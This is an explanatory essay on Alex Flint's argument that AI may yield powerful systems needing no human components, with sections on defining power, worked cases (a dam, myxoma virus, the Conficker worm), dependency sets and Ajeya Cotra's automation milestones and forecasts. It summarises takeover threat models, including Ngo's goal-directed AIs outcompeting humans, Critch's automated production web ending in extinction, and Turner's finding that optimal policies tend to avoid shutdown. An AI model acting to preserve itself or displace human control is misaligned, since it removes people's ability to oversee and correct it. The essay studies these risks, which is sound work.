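# Systems that shape the future without human components, and how their power could grow by small improvements

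## The argument in outline

A court depends on the people inside it. Judges hear the cases, clerks keep the records, lawyers draft the papers and officers deliver them. If all these people vanished, the building and the law books would remain, but no case would proceed. Banks, armies, ministries and companies depend on people in the same way. Google's search engine does too, though less visibly, since it needs people to maintain its machines and keep them powered.

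The court comes from *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, which Alex Flint posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in August 2021. Flint was then an independent researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. He proposed that AI may soon give people systems that shape the future without human components. People could then improve every part of such a system, as they have improved aeroplanes and telephones, and its power would grow over years or decades.

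The "epistemic minimalist" of the title tries to get by on as few beliefs as possible. Most arguments about danger from AI start by assuming what the AI will be like, for instance that it will have its own goals or arrive suddenly. Flint instead asked "what is the least we need to believe" to think AI deserves attention, and he tried to use only premises that people with very different pictures of AI could share. He usually worked this way. *July 2021*, a Long-Term Future Fund grant report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), gives the reasons for paying Flint $80,000 to continue his research. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the grant, wrote that Flint's posts take a broad problem and pare it down towards its essentials. Habryka also thought that something important sometimes got lost along the way, but he found even that useful because it helps to show where the important elements are.

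### Terms and premises

A *system* is an arrangement of parts that carry out a function, such as a court, a company, or a data centre with its suppliers. A *human building-block* is a person whose work a system needs to keep functioning. A court's building-blocks include the judge and the clerk, but not the litigant who uses it or the legislator who designed it, unless the court also needs their continuing work. Being a building-block does not give a person control of the system. A clerk cannot ordinarily redirect the justice system or shut it down, and Flint points out that a system's actions need not serve the interests of the people who make it up.

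*Incremental improvement* means making something better by repeatedly making small changes and keeping the ones that work. A system has *power*, in Flint's sense, when small changes to its design would cause much larger changes in the future of life on Earth.

Flint wrote the argument as running prose. Broken into steps, it goes like this:

1. Every powerful system that people have built so far needs human building-blocks.
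2. People are good at improving things they can tinker with.
3. People cannot tinker with human minds, so no powerful system is yet open to improvement at all levels.
4. Systems that have power and need no human building-blocks may soon be possible.
5. Once such systems are possible, people will deploy them.
6. People will improve these systems at every level, so the systems' power will grow over years or decades.
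7. Rapid gains in human power have raised existential risk in the past, so by default we should expect this one to do the same.

Existential risk, in step 7, is the risk of human extinction or of some other disaster from which humanity could never recover.

The first three premises describe the world as Flint saw it in 2021. For premise 2 he lists things people have improved bit by bit: aeroplanes, clothing, cookware, plumbing and mobile phones. He leaves out human minds because nobody has been able to change a mind, see whether it works better, and keep or undo the change. Together with premise 1, this implies that every powerful system contains parts its designers cannot improve in this way. A government can give its courts faster computers, clearer forms and new rules of procedure, but the judge who reads the file is, on this account, a fixed part, meaning one that stays the same while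 the things around it get better.

Premise 4 is the only one about a future technology. Flint words it cautiously, saying that systems that shape the future without human components may come soon. He calls machine learning the leading method but does not say which technique will produce them. Machines that run without people already exist, but he holds that they have no power of their own. A Mars rover, for example, influences the future only through the people who collect and use its data.

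Flint bases premise 5 on past behavior. Once it has become feasible to build a certain kind of powerful system, people have tended sooner or later to use it for their individual or collective goals. He acknowledges that people have agreed to do without some kinds of system, and he would welcome another such agreement for AI, but he doesn't think we should expect one by default.

Premise 6 follows from the others. If a powerful system has no human building-blocks, the obstacle in premise 3 is gone, and everything in the system is the sort of thing people are good at improving. The timescale of years or decades is the pace at which people usually improve things. Ordinary work by human engineers would be enough, so no machine has to redesign itself. Flint also notes that AI might one day make human minds open to tinkering too, in which case all powerful systems, including the old ones, would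 be open to improvement at every level. He takes no position on whether this will happen, because the argument needs only some powerful systems to be open in this way.

The argument moves from the power of systems in premise 6 to the power of people in step 7. Flint connects the two through premise 5, that people deploy the systems for their own ends. When the systems become more powerful, so do the people, at least for a while. He leaves open how long this lasts. People might lose the new power within minutes to a single AI that rapidly improves itself, lose it after decades to a tangle of AI services that nobody understands, or never lose it. All of these futures include a period in which humans gain power quickly, and Flint considers that period much more certain than anything that comes after it.

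### From attention to concern

The first four premises alone show that something new may be coming, which is a reason to look at it, but they do not show that it is bad. Flint compares this to finding an object in the solar system whose shape and motion are unlike those of any planet, moon or comet. Astronomers would study it, but nobody would yet call it a top concern.

Step 7 is meant to show why this is a concern. Flint's evidence is that humans have gained a great deal of power over roughly ten thousand years, and existential risk is much higher now than it was at the start. He leaves risk from AI out of the comparison because counting it would assume what he wants to prove. He also limits the claim to what happens by default, and accepts that some rapid gains in power have made the world safer. He gives the example of a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth, social influence and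 the ability to remake the physical world at will. For a typical teenager this would go badly, even by the teenager's own standards. It might go well if the power came slowly, in step with growing wisdom, or if it came with a wise adviser. Readers disputed the historical claim in the comments under the post, where this step drew the most direct challenge of any.

One of the two shorter arguments that complete the post is that humanity is not already handling the matter. In 2021, Flint thought companies were rolling out machine learning at just the speed that supply and demand would produce. A world that had thought carefully about the safest speed could have settled on the same one, but that would be a strange coincidence. Similarly, he says, if nuclear weapons were spreading at whatever rate the market favoured, an observer who knew nothing else would guess that nobody was coordinating.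 He adds that a gap between the market rate and the actual rate would not prove the world was on track, because it might only reflect haphazard regulation on top of haphazard development.

The other argument is that something can probably be done. Showing that nothing can be done would require a proof that every possible course of action would fail. Flint thinks people may have something close to such a proof for the eventual heat death of the universe, but that they have nothing like it for the development of AI. He recommends no particular course of action and says he has little to offer beyond this general argument.

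### What Flint leaves out

The seven steps do not depend on whether AI systems will be agents, have goals, or reason about the consequences of their actions. They also do not depend on whether progress is sudden or gradual (a fast or slow "take-off"), or on whether the world ends up with one powerful system or many, serving one master or many.

Flint's argument contrasts most clearly with one he cites, the "second species" argument that Richard Ngo, also a researcher on AI safety, set out in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Ngo argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals, because many training methods reward goal-directed behaviour. He also argues that these goals will by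 default conflict with what humans want, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are poor. Humanity could then end up as only the second most powerful species on Earth.

A reader who doubts that trained networks will have long-term goals can reject Ngo's argument at its second claim. That doubt doesn't affect Flint's argument, which doesn't involve goals. Ngo's argument also ends with humans losing power, while Flint's ends with humans gaining it, which he thinks is worrying enough.

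Flint defended the omissions by pointing to the recent history of AI alignment. Early discussion focused on fast take-off and on AI systems that improve themselves. Researchers later came to think that the situation was concerning whether take-off was fast or slow, so they stopped resting their arguments on fast take-off, though they had not refuted it. Flint expected the same to happen with agency and goal-directedness. He thought that a thorough understanding of both would be central to *solving* the alignment problem, but he denied that they were central to there being a problem.

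The argument also has a practical purpose. Scenarios about AI branch so quickly that it is easy to doubt any one of them, or to suspect that it is missing a premise. Flint wanted to isolate what all the branches share, so that people who disagree about the details would still have common ground.

### Three forms such a system could take

The argument leaves open what a powerful system without human building-blocks would look like. Flint describes three possibilities in an appendix, without predicting which will come first.

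The most familiar kind of system is a goal-directed agent like the one Ngo has in mind, an AI that pursues aims in the world and that people would deal with as another intelligent being.

Another possibility is that existing institutions lose their human parts a few at a time. Automation reaches factories first, then government offices and financial systems, and eventually the courts. Flint credits this picture to the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells it as a story about a "production web". Software companies begin to sell an assistant that can analyse a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so they adopt it too. Highly automated companies in materials, construction,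 real estate and utilities start trading mainly with one another, joined by manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they eventually need no input from companies outside the web, and within a few years software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of them.

Critch then retells the story with the order changed. In one version, engineers' work is automated before managers'; in another, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed by the companies. The outcome is the same each time because competition pushes towards it, whoever takes each step. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter which of them is in front. His story ends in human extinction because the companies use up resources that people need and machines do not. Flint's argument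 does not require that ending, but it takes from Critch the idea that an institution can stop depending on people without becoming anything like an agent. People living among such institutions would experience them more as surroundings than as a rival species, much as people experience the financial system now.

The remaining possibility is the emulated human mind, which the economist Robin Hanson explored in his book *The Age of Em*. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. A court staffed by emulated judges would have human-like minds in it, but Flint still counts it as having no human building-blocks because of premise 3. Nobody can tinker with a living judge's mind by trial and error, but people could do this with a mind that runs as software, so every part of the emulated court could be improved.

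### Reception

Five days after the post appeared, Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, summarised it in issue 162 of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research that he wrote in a personal capacity. His summary made four claims: AI could be the first thing to have long-term influence without using humans as building-blocks; rapid gains in human power tend to raise existential risk; nobody has made a considered decision about how to roll AI out; and there are so many possible actions that some of them should help. Shah thought one could quibble with the wording of several of these claims, but that this sort of argument "basically works". However, he thought it showed only that AI risk is worth looking into, and that justifying a specific remedy, including the alignment research already under way, requires much more specific and detailed arguments.

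When LessWrong's readers voted on the posts of 2021, Flint's came 117th of the 149 that had received at least one review, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023). Critch's story of the production web came 20th.

Flint favourably reviewed his own post more than a year later, in a review listed in *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*. He thought the argument had become more relevant as machine learning models improved, and that it fitted systems such as the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E much better than arguments about agents and their goals did. He also stated the central worry more bluntly than the post had, as one about people quickly gaining power and misusing it. He suggested that the most useful next step would be to compare the argument directly with other accounts of AI risk.

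## What it means for a system to have power over the future

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* ties power to the design of systems, such as finance, justice, government and international cooperation, although the word usually refers to the power of a person or a government. Flint's first premise is that every powerful system has so far needed people inside it. This premise depends on what counts as power in this sense, and the definition is less precise than it first appears.

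### Effect divided by change

Let D be the size of a change to a system's design, and E the size of the change's effect on the future of life on Earth. A system has power over the future if people could make at least one small change to its design for which E/D is very large.

If a legislature cuts the time limit for suing over a broken contract from six years to three, only one word of the statute changes. But thousands of people then lose claims they would have won, and firms keep their records and write their contracts differently. A single small change to a legal system can therefore affect many people's futures, even though other changes, such as repainting a courtroom, have no such consequences.

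Under Flint's definition, a system's power is how sensitive the future is to changes in that system. A machine that did enormous damage would have little power in this sense if it would have done the same damage however its builders had varied it. In practice, large effects and power go together, because almost anything with a large effect can be changed in some small way, such as cutting a wire, that would alter the outcome.

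The ratio is hard to measure because E and D have no common unit. If engineers decide to make a planned dam a metre higher, the change is tiny as a line on a drawing but large as a quantity of concrete, so the ratio depends on which one we measure. Cost or effort is probably the best measure of D, because Flint's later premises are about what people can easily tinker with. Choosing a measure for E is harder, since it might be a number of lives, a number of species or a sum of money, and there is no accepted way to convert between them. We can therefore use the ratio to distinguish a justice system from a toaster, but not to rank a justice system against a banking system.

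Flint also gives no period over which to count the effect. This matters because almost any change could have large effects by accident over a long enough time. For example, a new railway timetable might lead two strangers to meet and have a child, and a few centuries later thousands of people could be alive who otherwise would not have been. Without some further condition, the timetable would count as being as powerful as the constitution.

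A definition of power could also require that someone can control the effect. The political scientist William Riker discussed a similar view in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), in which influence is the ability to restrict outcomes, so a person who cannot narrow the range of what might happen has no control over the future. The timetable fails this test because nobody could use it to choose who is born in 300 years.

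Flint counts a system as powerful whether or not anyone can control it. That is enough for the start of his argument, because a system with huge effects deserves attention even if nobody can steer it. But his argument requires control later, when he moves from the power of systems to the power of the people who deploy them, because a system its owners can't steer gives them little beyond the choice of whether to set it off.

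### Power over people, and power to reach many goals

Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) gives the best-known definition of power in political science. It defines power as a relation between people, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who turns traffic off its usual route has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, since they would keep to the right anyway.

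Dahl measured A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the chance that B acts in a certain way if A intervenes and p₂ is the chance if A does not. In his example, a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. The measure does not depend on what A intends. If a son reliably goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn, M is negative for mowing, and Dahl was willing to call this a kind of negative power.

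Like Flint's ratio, M compares what happens with and without some intervention. But M doesn't measure how much is at stake, so a professor who can make one student read one book scores as high as a president who can reliably start a war. Dahl also deliberately limited the relation to people and groups of people, excluding objects. By his definition, a factory that kills every fish in a river has no power until people respond to it, whereas Flint counts the deaths of the fish even before anyone responds.

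Dahl also ran into the problem of units. He could get ten students to take an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought the question of who had more power had no answer, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale. E has the same problem, and it has to combine even more quantities.

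More recently, the AI paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives power because it helps with most things a person might want. A person in physical restraints has little power because the restraints make most goals harder to reach. The paper's coauthors include Rohin Shah, whose comments on Flint's argument appear above, and Andrew Critch, who wrote the production web story described there.

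Their formal version concerns an agent that moves between states of a small, fully described world. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards when pursuing goal R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent can't control it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent looks far ahead.

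Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With more options, its power rises towards 1. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, keeping its options open is best for most goals.

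In this definition, γ sets the time period, which Flint leaves open. The result still depends on which goals are averaged. For example, if the only goal included is being in the dead end, the dead end has the most power.

A system can have one of these kinds of power without the other. A switch that closes the only floodgate protecting a low-lying country offers only two options, but its design matters enormously to the future, so it is powerful by Flint's definition. A large fortune that its owner never spends has many possible uses but has so far had no effect. The formal definition also requires an agent with goals, an assumption Flint was trying to avoid. Under a looser version that doesn't require one, a system has a wide *range of action* if people could get many different outcomes from it by giving it different instructions.

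### Power that passes through people

Flint gives two examples of machines that run without people but have no power of their own. One is NASA's Mars rover Curiosity, which can perform a few basic functions unaided but influences the future only through the people who use its data. The other is the Clock of the Long Now, a mechanical clock that its designers want to run for ten thousand years. It would keep time with nobody there, but Flint says it would affect the future only through people observing and discussing it.

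Taken literally, this excludes influence that passes through people, which rules out too much. A court's judgment changes things when a debtor pays or an employer rewrites its contracts. A search engine affects the people who read its results, and a central bank's interest rate does nothing until borrowers and lenders respond. On the literal reading, finance and justice, which Flint gives as examples of powerful systems, would have no power of their own. Neither would an AI that set prices or advised ministers.

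Whether people are free to ignore a system is only a rough test of its power over the future. The test has some merit, since data from Mars are useless until somebody decides to study them, while a debtor who ignores a judgment may lose the house anyway. But this freedom is a matter of degree, and the test sorts the cases badly. Research on the surface of Mars depends heavily on what Curiosity sends back, and people ignore search results all the time.

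I think it is better to distinguish between the people who do a system's work and the people it acts on. The engineers who send Curiosity its commands and the scientists who interpret its signals do part of the work of exploring Mars. The rover is one component of a larger system that includes them, and in that sense it has no power of its own. A debtor who pays up is part of the future that the court changes, and isn't doing the court's work. Influence through people therefore counts as a system's power when they are the people it acts on.

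This version of the distinction keeps Flint's conclusion about the rover but changes the one about the clock. Visitors do none of the clock's work, so any effect it has on them is its own, and it lacks power only because that effect is probably small. The distinction is also less clear when the people affected pass the effect along, as when readers forward a false story to their friends. But under this version, courts, banks and search engines still have the power that Flint says they have.

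### A dam

A plain dam is among the oldest things people have made that act without staff. A wall across a valley with an open spillway holds back water, floods the land behind it, traps silt and blocks migrating fish. None of this requires a person to be there or to react. A small change in the dam's height or position can determine whether a village or a wetland survives. The dam therefore has power in Flint's sense, though only over one river and the land around it.

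A hydroelectric dam needs operators, and its turbines need spare parts. A dam that is only a wall needs no one from day to day, but without inspection and repair it will eventually fail, perhaps after many decades.

People can also improve a dam by raising the wall, widening the spillway or adding a passage for fish, and engineers learn from each dam how to build the next. This is a difficulty for Flint's claim that no powerful system is open to improvement at every level, because a bare dam has no human parts and engineers can work on all of it. Yet centuries of improvement have not given dams the power to alter the future in general, because a better dam still only holds back water.

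### The myxoma virus

A harder case for premise 1 is the myxoma virus, which Australian scientists released among wild rabbits in 1950. Rabbits had become the country's worst vertebrate pest. The virus does little harm to its natural host in South America, but in European rabbits it causes a lethal disease called myxomatosis. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) describe the release in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. Between March and November, researchers inoculated rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley. The virus spread poorly and seemed to die out. In December it reappeared, and over one summer mosquitoes carried it across much of south-eastern Australia.

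The strain killed up to 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, and some local populations lost 99% or more. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) puts the fall in rabbit numbers at over 90%. Two years later, a landowner in north-western France inoculated two rabbits with another strain to clear his own estate of rabbits. That virus spread through Western Europe despite strenuous efforts to stop it, and killed an estimated 99% of the wild rabbits in Britain.

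A small change to the virus can have a large effect. It has about 158 distinct genes, and Kerr and colleagues list experiments in which disabling just one of them, M005, left a virus that produced only a patch of diseased skin, which soon healed.

The size of the effect is still uncertain, though. Nobody knows how many rabbits Australia had in 1950, and the scientists who guessed that tens of millions died in the first epidemic warned that they had little basis for the figure. The size of the effect also depends on the period measured. Slightly milder strains soon displaced the original because rabbits infected with them lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. The rabbits also became more resistant. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits after successive epidemics and infected them in the laboratory with the same, somewhat weakened strain.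 Over seven years, the share that died fell from 90% to 26%.

The virus then changed again, and strains collected in the 1990s caused a new and highly lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (2022) interprets this as an adaptation to the rabbits' resistance. Rabbit numbers never returned to their old level. Cooke, Chudleigh and colleagues (2013) estimated that biological control had earned Australian agriculture A$70 billion over 60 years. That figure also covers a second rabbit virus, which Australia began releasing in late 1996, according to CSIRO's *Rabbit Biocontrol*.

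No one has steered the more recent effects of myxoma virus. A variant that also infects hares appeared in Spain in 2018 and reached Austria in 2025. *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV* (Auer, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) records 235 diseased hares and 10 diseased rabbits from 89 municipalities there. The variant then spread to the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary.

So the virus has power and needs no people. If everyone vanished tomorrow, it would go on infecting rabbits. Flint could object that nobody *constructed* it, since people only chose a strain, kept it going in laboratory rabbits for forty years and released it. That is a fair point about the word, but the premise would still fail as soon as anyone released a virus of their own design.

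The virus falls short on improvement. Natural selection keeps the small changes that help it spread, whatever farmers would prefer. People have had little success in changing the virus once it was loose. When researchers released a more lethal strain in Australia, the strains already in the field outcompeted it. People could still improve the virus's surroundings. From 1968 they released European rabbit fleas to carry it, and rabbit numbers fell again for a time before resistance rose further.

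### The Conficker worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Conficker, a worm that first appeared in November 2008, spread through a flaw in Windows and on USB sticks. The security company Trend Micro estimates that it infected up to nine million computers at its peak. According to Purdue cyberTAP, a cybersecurity programme at Purdue University, the worm did no damage by itself. It joined the machines into a network that its makers could use later.

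While that network worked, Conficker could do more kinds of things than any dam or virus. Its makers could in principle have sent it any program, to steal passwords, send spam or wipe disks. They could also improve the worm, and eWeek reported in 2009 that they had updated it several times. Most of Conficker's power in Flint's sense came from the potential for a few lines of new code to change what happened on millions of computers at once.

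Defenders then took over the internet addresses from which the worm fetched its instructions. Six years later, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that the worm's makers had abandoned it and that nearly a million machines were still infected. According to Dark Reading's *Conficker*, Trend Micro's software blocked it about 330,000 times in 2017, slightly more than in either of the two years before. Mozi, a newer worm that infects internet-connected household devices, is also still spreading, more than two years after an update in late 2023 that should have dismantled it.

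The Conficker worm kept copying itself after its makers stopped working on it, but by then it had lost nearly all its power, because nobody could any longer make the small change that would have had a large effect. It could run without an operator, but it still depended on the people who owned, powered and connected the computers it ran on, and it would have stopped soon after those people disappeared.

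### What remains of premise 1

Flint's premise is too strong as stated. A dam on its own and the myxoma virus both shape the future of living things without human components, so the arrival of such systems would not in itself be new.

A narrower claim fits these cases better. Before AI, people had made things that acted on the world without staff, but none combined lasting influence, a wide range of action and continued improvement by people. Dams last and people can improve them, but they do one thing. The virus has lasted for more than seventy years, but hardly anyone has been able to direct it. Conficker could have done many things, and its makers improved it, but they lost control of it within a few years. A few examples cannot prove that no exception exists, but Flint's argument needs only the narrower claim. He expects power to grow because people keep improving systems that can affect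 the future in many ways, which they could not do for long with the dam, the virus or the worm.

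## What it means for a system to be made of people

Before we can say that a system has no human components, we need a rule for deciding who is a component and who is merely involved with it. Most of the people who powered and connected the computers infected by the Conficker worm did not know it was there, so it sounds odd to say that the worm was made of them. But Flint counts the workers who maintain power generators among the building-blocks of Google's search engine, and many of them probably never think about Google at work.

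### Components, owners, users and others

People relate to Google's search engine in different ways. A technician who replaces a failed disk in a data centre is a component of it. A shareholder is an owner, someone who types in a query is a user, and the programmer who worked out how to rank the results is a designer. An advertiser who pays to appear beside the results is a customer. People whose writing or clicks Google uses to train its ranking software are sources of training data.

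Only the component is a human building-block, because the search engine needs the component's continuing work. A shareholder can be inactive for years without affecting a single search, users receive the output, and designers have made their contribution once the design exists. One person can have several roles. A programmer who designed the ranking software and still repairs it is both a designer and a component. This is common in large software services, which need frequent repairs and updates.

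Sources of training data are a disputed case. A language model trained on the novels of Dickens needs nothing more from Dickens, and it would still run if every living novelist vanished. This makes the novelists look like designers, whose work is already in the machine. But some systems need new data all the time. A search engine that stopped receiving new pages could still answer questions about the French Revolution, but within days it would be useless for news. So the people who write web pages are building-blocks of the search engine if we take its function to be keeping people up to date, but not if we take it to be finding existing pages.

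A similar dispute concerns customers. Without advertisers, Google could not pay for electricity, so in an everyday sense it needs them. But the electricity company needs the money largely because its workers and suppliers want to be paid. If machines did all of that work, much of the need for customers would disappear. Customers also don't have to be people. In Critch's production web, automated companies keep buying from one another after their human staff have gone.

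Some systems also need people as customers or users, because their function is to serve somebody. A court without litigants has no cases to hear. If this need counted, even a court run entirely by machines would fail the removal test. It is better to take away only the work that people do and leave demand unchanged. For a court, we can imagine that lawsuits still arrive and ask whether anyone, or anything, would deal with them.

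By this rule, the people who kept Conficker-infected computers running were building-blocks of the worm. They never agreed to this, but Flint's notion does not require people to consent or even to know.

### Everything a system needs

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint calls the full collection of things behind the search engine its "transitive closure of dependencies". The phrase comes from mathematics, and the simpler name used here is the *dependency set*. To find it, draw a dot for every machine, material and job, and draw an arrow from x to y whenever x needs y in order to keep working. The dependency set of a system s is then

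D(s) = every y that we can reach from s by following one or more arrows.

We would start by listing what the system needs directly, then add what those things need, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. Loops are not a problem, because each item goes on the list only once. For example, a power station needs computer chips, and a chip factory needs power. The people on the finished list are the system's human building-blocks.

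The dots have to stand for jobs rather than individuals, because a court can replace any particular clerk but cannot do without clerks altogether. Backup supplies are harder to draw. A data centre with both a grid connection and diesel generators can lose either one, but not both. If we draw arrows to both, the set will include some people the data centre could manage without, but if we draw neither, we miss the fact that it needs at least one of the two supplies. The cautious choice is to draw both and treat the people in the set as people the system may need. We can then apply the removal test, which means working out what would happen to the output if all of them disappeared, to see whether the system needs any of them.

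Suppose somebody in Leeds asks Google how tall Ben Nevis is. The answer arrives in under a second, and no human acts between the question and the answer. Nobody at Google reads the question or chooses the results. But the answer depends on software, servers, routers and electricity, and these depend on the engineers who repair the software, the technicians who maintain the servers and routers, and the workers at the power station. The equipment also depends on the people who make chips, transformers and cooling equipment, and on the miners who dig up the raw materials. All these people depend on the farmers who feed them and the teachers who trained them.

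Flint says only that the set contains a huge number of people. It is probably so large that we can learn little about search engines in particular from its size. A barber's shop needs electricity, steel scissors and food for the barber, so its dependency set also extends through much of the economy. Flint's argument depends on whether a system's set contains anybody at all.

Farmers are in the dependency set mainly because technicians and other workers have to eat. If a robot replaces one technician, the farmers stay in the set, because the search engine still needs plenty of other people who eat. A job leaves the set only when no path of dependence leads to it any more, so automating the visible part of a task removes few people. Suppose a library has ten staff answering questions at a desk, and a thousand more people supply it with books, heat and light. If a computer takes over the desk,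 ten of the 1,010 jobs go, but the library now needs people who make and repair computers, so the dependency set could easily end up larger.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee described the same problem for physical work. For many tasks, he said, a robot might do 99% of the work but still need a person for the rest. That remaining work is scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a human for one awkward job, that human has to be at the mine.

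The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar argument about office work. He says that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will still have to do the essential, hard-to-describe work between those tasks. In software, his example, many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster than before. Narayanan accepts that this precedent doesn't guarantee people will still be needed. It covers about a year, and AI may later learn to do the work between tasks.

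Past automation mostly replaced one job at a time, because machines were built for specific tasks. Cotra expects robots that can do many kinds of work. A robot that could maintain servers, power lines and mining equipment would simultaneously cut many of the paths through which a system depends on people. The dependency set shows how much work such machines would have to do, but it doesn't show that they could never do it.

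### How much would remain

Flint's version of the removal test has two answers, since a system either keeps functioning without people or stops. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, turned it into a scale by considering how much output would remain. She proposes three thresholds for any sector of the economy:

- *Adequacy* is the point at which machines can first produce something without people, however little.
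- *Parity* is the point at which losing the AIs would first do more harm to output than losing the people.
- *Supremacy* is the point at which removing the people would first increase output.

Let Y be the output of people and AIs together, A the output if the people leave, and P the output if the AIs leave. Adequacy means A > 0. Parity means that output would fall more if the AIs left than if the people left (Y − P > Y − A), which is the same as A > P. Supremacy means A > Y.

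The following invented figures show a country's mine output in thousands of tonnes of ore a year, assuming that people working without AI always produce the same amount.

| Stage | People and AIs together (Y) | People alone (P) | AIs alone (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Just past adequacy | 120 | 80 | 2 |
| Just past parity | 200 | 80 | 90 |
| Just past supremacy | 500 | 80 | 510 |

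In the first row, the mines lose 100% of their output without the people and 20% without the AIs. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and AIs make each other more productive. Cotra gives the example of farming, where she thinks yields would fall by well over 90% without machines and by 100% without farmers.

People are still very useful at parity. In the third row, the AIs can produce 90 on their own, and adding people raises this to 200. Cotra earlier defined the "full automation" of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. She calls the figure arbitrary and places this point somewhat beyond parity. At supremacy, people are a burden, which Cotra compares to chess, where a human teamed with a computer can help it to a draw only by deferring to it on every move, and anyone who wanted the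 most wins per dollar would leave the human out.

According to Cotra, every major sector is still in the first row, and removing people would reduce its output by 100%. This is true only if the removal test runs long enough for machines to wear out and for stocks of fuel and spare parts to run down. A solar panel would keep generating electricity for years after its owner disappeared, and Google would probably keep answering queries until something important broke.

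Cotra also removes fewer people than Flint does, because she takes them out of one sector at a time and leaves everyone else in place. If AI agents could make progress in AI research on their own, research would have reached adequacy even if people still ran the power stations that supplied the agents. Flint's test removes the power station workers too. A sector can therefore reach Cotra's supremacy while its dependency set still contains many people.

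### The six milestones

Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She expects these sectors to set the pace for the others. AI production includes chips, chip factories, the machines inside those factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if AI agents replaced all the human researchers, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she was not sure, and expected adequacy within a couple of years. Parity could then take another couple of years. *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an investor update from Elicit, which makes AI research tools, gives Cotra's date for parity as early 2030 and that of Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, as early 2031. In her newsletter,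 Planned Obsolescence, Cotra put research supremacy within a year of parity, which would mean about 2031. She expected the gap to be short because parity would amount to having millions of researchers working on AI, where there are now thousands.

The three milestones for AI production come later in this forecast. Cotra expects the AIs that follow research supremacy to learn new skills from far less data than current ones need, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make semiconductors. Production adequacy, parity and supremacy would then depend mainly on deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to control. Elicit gives a date of "perhaps 2032" for automation of the whole production chain, but doesn't attribute it to Cotra. Production adequacy is close to what she calls self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died.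 She told Lee that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years.

AI agents may pass the first threshold, adequacy, without anyone noticing. Cotra suggests that tens of thousands of agents, writing huge amounts of terrible code, might already be able to advance AI research slightly over several years. To find out, a company would have to send its researchers home and accept a catastrophic fall in progress. No company would do this when the agents were only just adequate. By the time a company had a commercial reason to try, the agents would probably be far more than adequate.

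Newer evidence suggests that the research dates may be too late. In November 2026, METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cotra works, reported on its investigation of the AI company Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR thought AI was the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, taken at face value, this pointed to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had forecast.

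Days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their milestone is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is a slightly stricter form of parity, since most companies do not employ the world's best researchers. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Before the METR report, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

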